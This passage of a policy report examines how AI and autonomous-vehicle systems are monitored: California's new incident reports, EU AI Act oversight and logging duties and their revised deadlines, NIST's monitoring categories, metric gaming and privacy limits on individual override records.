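| Miles per disengagement | 7,143 | 2,439 |

Company A appears to be almost three times as good. Suppose it then improves its software, so that the cars disengage only once every 3,000 miles in cities, and moves its testing to company B's mix of roads. Its score falls from about 7,100 to 3,600 miles, even though its cars drive better. Reweighting by road type, as with the support tickets, would show the improvement.

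The number also depended on the drivers. A cautious driver takes over often, which lowers the number, while an inattentive driver may never take over. A company could improve its ranking by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make its tests more dangerous.

For companies with few disengagements, much of the difference could be chance. Six disengagements in 100,000 miles is about 16,700 miles per disengagement, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7,700 to 45,000.

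The reports also left out cars in commercial service, because only companies with testing permits had to file reports. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All permit holders together logged about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

Nobody had to report cars that stopped and blocked traffic. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described emergency calls about such cars, including some that had blocked lanes for hours. It said the known cases were probably a fraction of the total. The DMV learned of them from social media and the news. California therefore had years of data on takeovers but no systematic record of these stoppages.

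### What California asks for now

The DMV concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules replace them with several reports, and companies must now file operational data monthly or quarterly.

| Report | What counts | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a fault stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
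| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Distance | Total miles travelled | Testing and deployment |

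Companies must also report collisions under either type of permit. The report on an immobilised car must include how long it was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. These details relate much more directly to harm than a count of takeovers does. The braking reports address rear-end collisions, which made up 58 percent of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

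Which events the new reports cover still depends on definitions, such as that of immobilisation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights but eventually completed their trips. The California State Assembly gives this as an example of immobilisation, but a car that starts moving again by itself may not meet the definition.

Dropping precautionary takeovers also loses useful information. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car hasn't slowed for a cyclist. If the software was working as designed but made a bad decision, the company has to judge whether this was a system failure. If it decides it wasn't, the takeover goes unreported, although it may be the most informative event of the day. Singh and colleagues' proposal to sort overrides by cause would have kept such cases. California instead requires reports for only one cause and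 lets the company decide when it applies.

Self-reporting also depends on companies being honest. The DMV revoked the permit of another robotaxi company, Cruise, after claims that the company had paused a crash video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to monitor their AI systems but largely lets them choose what to measure. Its main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and to some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

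Article 72, as currently worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must also write a monitoring plan, but the article doesn't specify a baseline, a tolerance or a schedule of tests.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this requirement will be hard to enforce and that focusing on providers neglects workplace causes of bias.

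Article 26 covers the deployer. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions;
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it.

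None of these articles requires anyone to track override rates, check whether overrides were right or test what staff can do without the system. A hospital must choose competent overseers, but it doesn't have to check later whether they are still competent. A provider could make override counts compulsory for its system by requiring them in the instructions, but it may be reluctant to ask for figures that could make its product look unreliable.

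The Act's rule on AI literacy doesn't fill this gap. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires organisations only to take measures to support AI literacy, and states that they need not guarantee any individual's level. Even the stricter original rule concerned knowledge of AI, not the ability to read a scan without it.

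### What the logs have to show

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must also record events automatically. activeMind.legal's *Article 12* lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, supporting the provider's monitoring and supporting the deployer's monitoring. The article does not list the data that most systems must record. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, however, the logs must identify the people who verified a match, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*.

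A typical log contains inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. This is one reading of the law, and a provider could reply that Article 12 doesn't mention such events. The argument is still sound as practical advice, because nobody can count overrides later if the log stores only the AI's proposal and not the person's final decision. aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a compliance guide, similarly recommends recording users' changes and actions.

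Even a complete log shows only that someone could intervene and what they did. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. By their standard, an organisation would also need to measure missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

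### When the European rules apply

The 2026 amendments postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* compares the old and new deadlines.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 14 and 26, for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
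| Articles 12, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72, provider monitoring | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 (binding) | 2 September 2027 (voluntary) |

Article 72 stayed on schedule because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. However, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. It obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that don't apply until then at the earliest, and the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until then either.

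The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of required contents, which could have set a common minimum for what providers measure. The amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility is reasonable, since a hiring tool and a credit model need different tests, but it will also make providers' results harder to compare. If the Commission publishes the guidance on the last permitted day, providers will have three months to use it before the first high-risk duties apply.

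Other guidance is also incomplete. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves will follow.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. The exemption fits poorly with what is known about drift, because a system can get worse even if nobody changes it, as Kopanitsa found. An exempt system could deteriorate for years without triggering the Act's monitoring duties, though other laws, such as those on medical devices, might still apply.

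### What American experts reported to NIST

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, although a White House memorandum sets monitoring requirements for federal agencies. NIST AI 800-4, a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents experts' views on what makes monitoring difficult but imposes no duties.

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments by theme. NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists the six resulting categories of monitoring. The last column of this table adds an example of each.

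| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Completion rates by type of task |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Requests sent to the wrong servers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, with high-quality output? | Users' feedback on its explanations |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Malicious instructions hidden in a document |
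| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether a deployer keeps its logs for six months |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on users' wellbeing |

Unaided skill has no obvious place in this scheme. It comes closest to human factors, but Rao and colleagues cover only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which arguably excludes a doctor's performance with the system switched off.

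Besides the missing baselines and deviation thresholds, the experts reported too little research on feedback loops between people and AI, in which each changes the other's behaviour. They also said that monitoring methods lacked trusted standards, and that it was difficult to detect drift and to combine logs from different parts of a system. They had not settled how often to monitor or how to combine automated checks with human ones.

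These findings are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how often monitoring fails or how much harm results. The participants were already interested in the subject, and the papers were not a random sample. The findings do help explain why the European rules are vague about measurements. Without agreed methods, a law that set exact figures could easily set the wrong ones, as California did.

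### When a measure becomes a target

When people stand to gain or lose from a measure, they have a reason to change the number without changing what it was meant to show. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Miles per disengagement was vulnerable to it because a company could improve its score by choosing easier roads.

Override rates would be an equally poor target. Suppose a hospital wants to show regulators that its doctors exercise real oversight, so it requires them to override at least 10 percent of an AI's recommendations. If the AI is wrong 4 percent of the time, a doctor who catches every mistake still has to reject six correct recommendations in every 100. If the hospital instead caps overrides at 5 percent and the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, even the best doctor has to accept five mistakes in every 100 recommendations.

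Measures of skill can have the same problem. A doctor whose pay depended on the adenoma detection rate would have less reason to search carefully after finding a patient's first adenoma, because further ones don't raise the rate. Staff who must pass an unaided test could practise the kinds of case it usually contains and neglect rarer ones.

One protection is to use measures that are hard to improve together by cheating. A car company could reduce its hard-braking reports by making its cars brake more gently, but collisions might then rise, and it has to report those too. A hospital can combine the override rate with expert grading of both accepted and rejected outputs. If doctors rejected good recommendations to meet a quota, the graders would find many unjustified overrides. Planted errors are also harder to game if staff cannot predict when they will appear.

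Keeping monitoring separate from pay and promotion also gives people less reason to distort the figures, though a manager who sees a colleague's poor results may find it hard to ignore them.

### The case for individual records

A log of which doctor rejected which recommendation helps a hospital detect drift, but it also records that doctor's performance. The same is true of scores on unaided tests and records of which planted errors a doctor missed.

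The strongest reason to keep individual records is that averages can hide a loss of skill, as in the support-team example. Individual records show who needs training and let the organisation separate changes in people's skill from the effects of staff joining and leaving.

Safety can also require identifying individual staff. If one nurse misses several planted errors on a ward where mistakes can kill, reporting that the ward's average is acceptable doesn't protect that nurse's patients.

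### The case for aggregation

Individual results are often too noisy to support decisions about a person. A manager who rewarded or punished doctors for their adenoma detection rates after 40 colonoscopies each would mostly be responding to chance differences.

Logging overrides can also change how often employees make them. Like the judges facing re-election, an employee who expects to answer for every override might follow the AI more often because that is easier to defend. The override rate would then fall because of the logging itself.

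Some kinds of monitoring don't require staff names. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from systemic oversight, which often uses data aggregated over days or weeks to find problems such as model drift. An organisation looking for clusters of overrides that might indicate an AI error needs to know the type of case, but rarely who was on duty.

### Data protection and works councils

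European law allows individual records but restricts them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that an employer can link to an identifiable person, and the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, may collect only the data that purpose requires, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. An employer that records overrides to monitor an AI system therefore can't simply reuse them to decide who gets a bonus.

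The GDPR may also require the employer to assess the risks to staff beforehand, in a data protection impact assessment. If it does, Article 26 requires deployers to use the provider's information in that assessment. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this doesn't give workers a veto.

National rules can go further. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the provision that lets member states keep or introduce laws, and encourage collective agreements, that are more favourable to workers. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor staff behaviour or performance, so an employer would normally have to agree with the council on how to log overrides before logging begins.

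Using AI to analyse the logs can create further legal duties. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A company that bought AI software to score employees on their overrides could become the deployer of a second high-risk system.

### Keeping useful records with fewer names

An organisation can replace names with codes and give the key to someone outside line management. Managers then see only group results, such as the number of people below the minimum score, while each employee sees their own score. The organisation and staff representatives can agree in advance when someone may use the key, for example after repeated missed errors in dangerous work. Coded records are still personal data under the GDPR while the organisation can link them to people.

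Group results can also reveal individual scores. Suppose a team of nine has an average unaided score of 72. A tenth person joins, the others' scores stay the same, and the average drops to 70. The total has risen from 648 to 700, so anyone who knows both averages can work out that the newcomer scored 52. A small organisation may need to pool several teams or publish results less often, although with either change it would take longer to notice a problem.

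An organisation that deletes all its records after the six-month minimum can't compare this year's overrides with last year's. If it deletes the codes linking skill-test scores to individuals before the second test, it can't tell whose skill has changed. It can instead keep the coded scores until the second test, calculate how much each person's score changed and then delete the codes. If enough people took both tests, it can keep the distribution of changes for later comparisons without keeping a permanent file on each employee.
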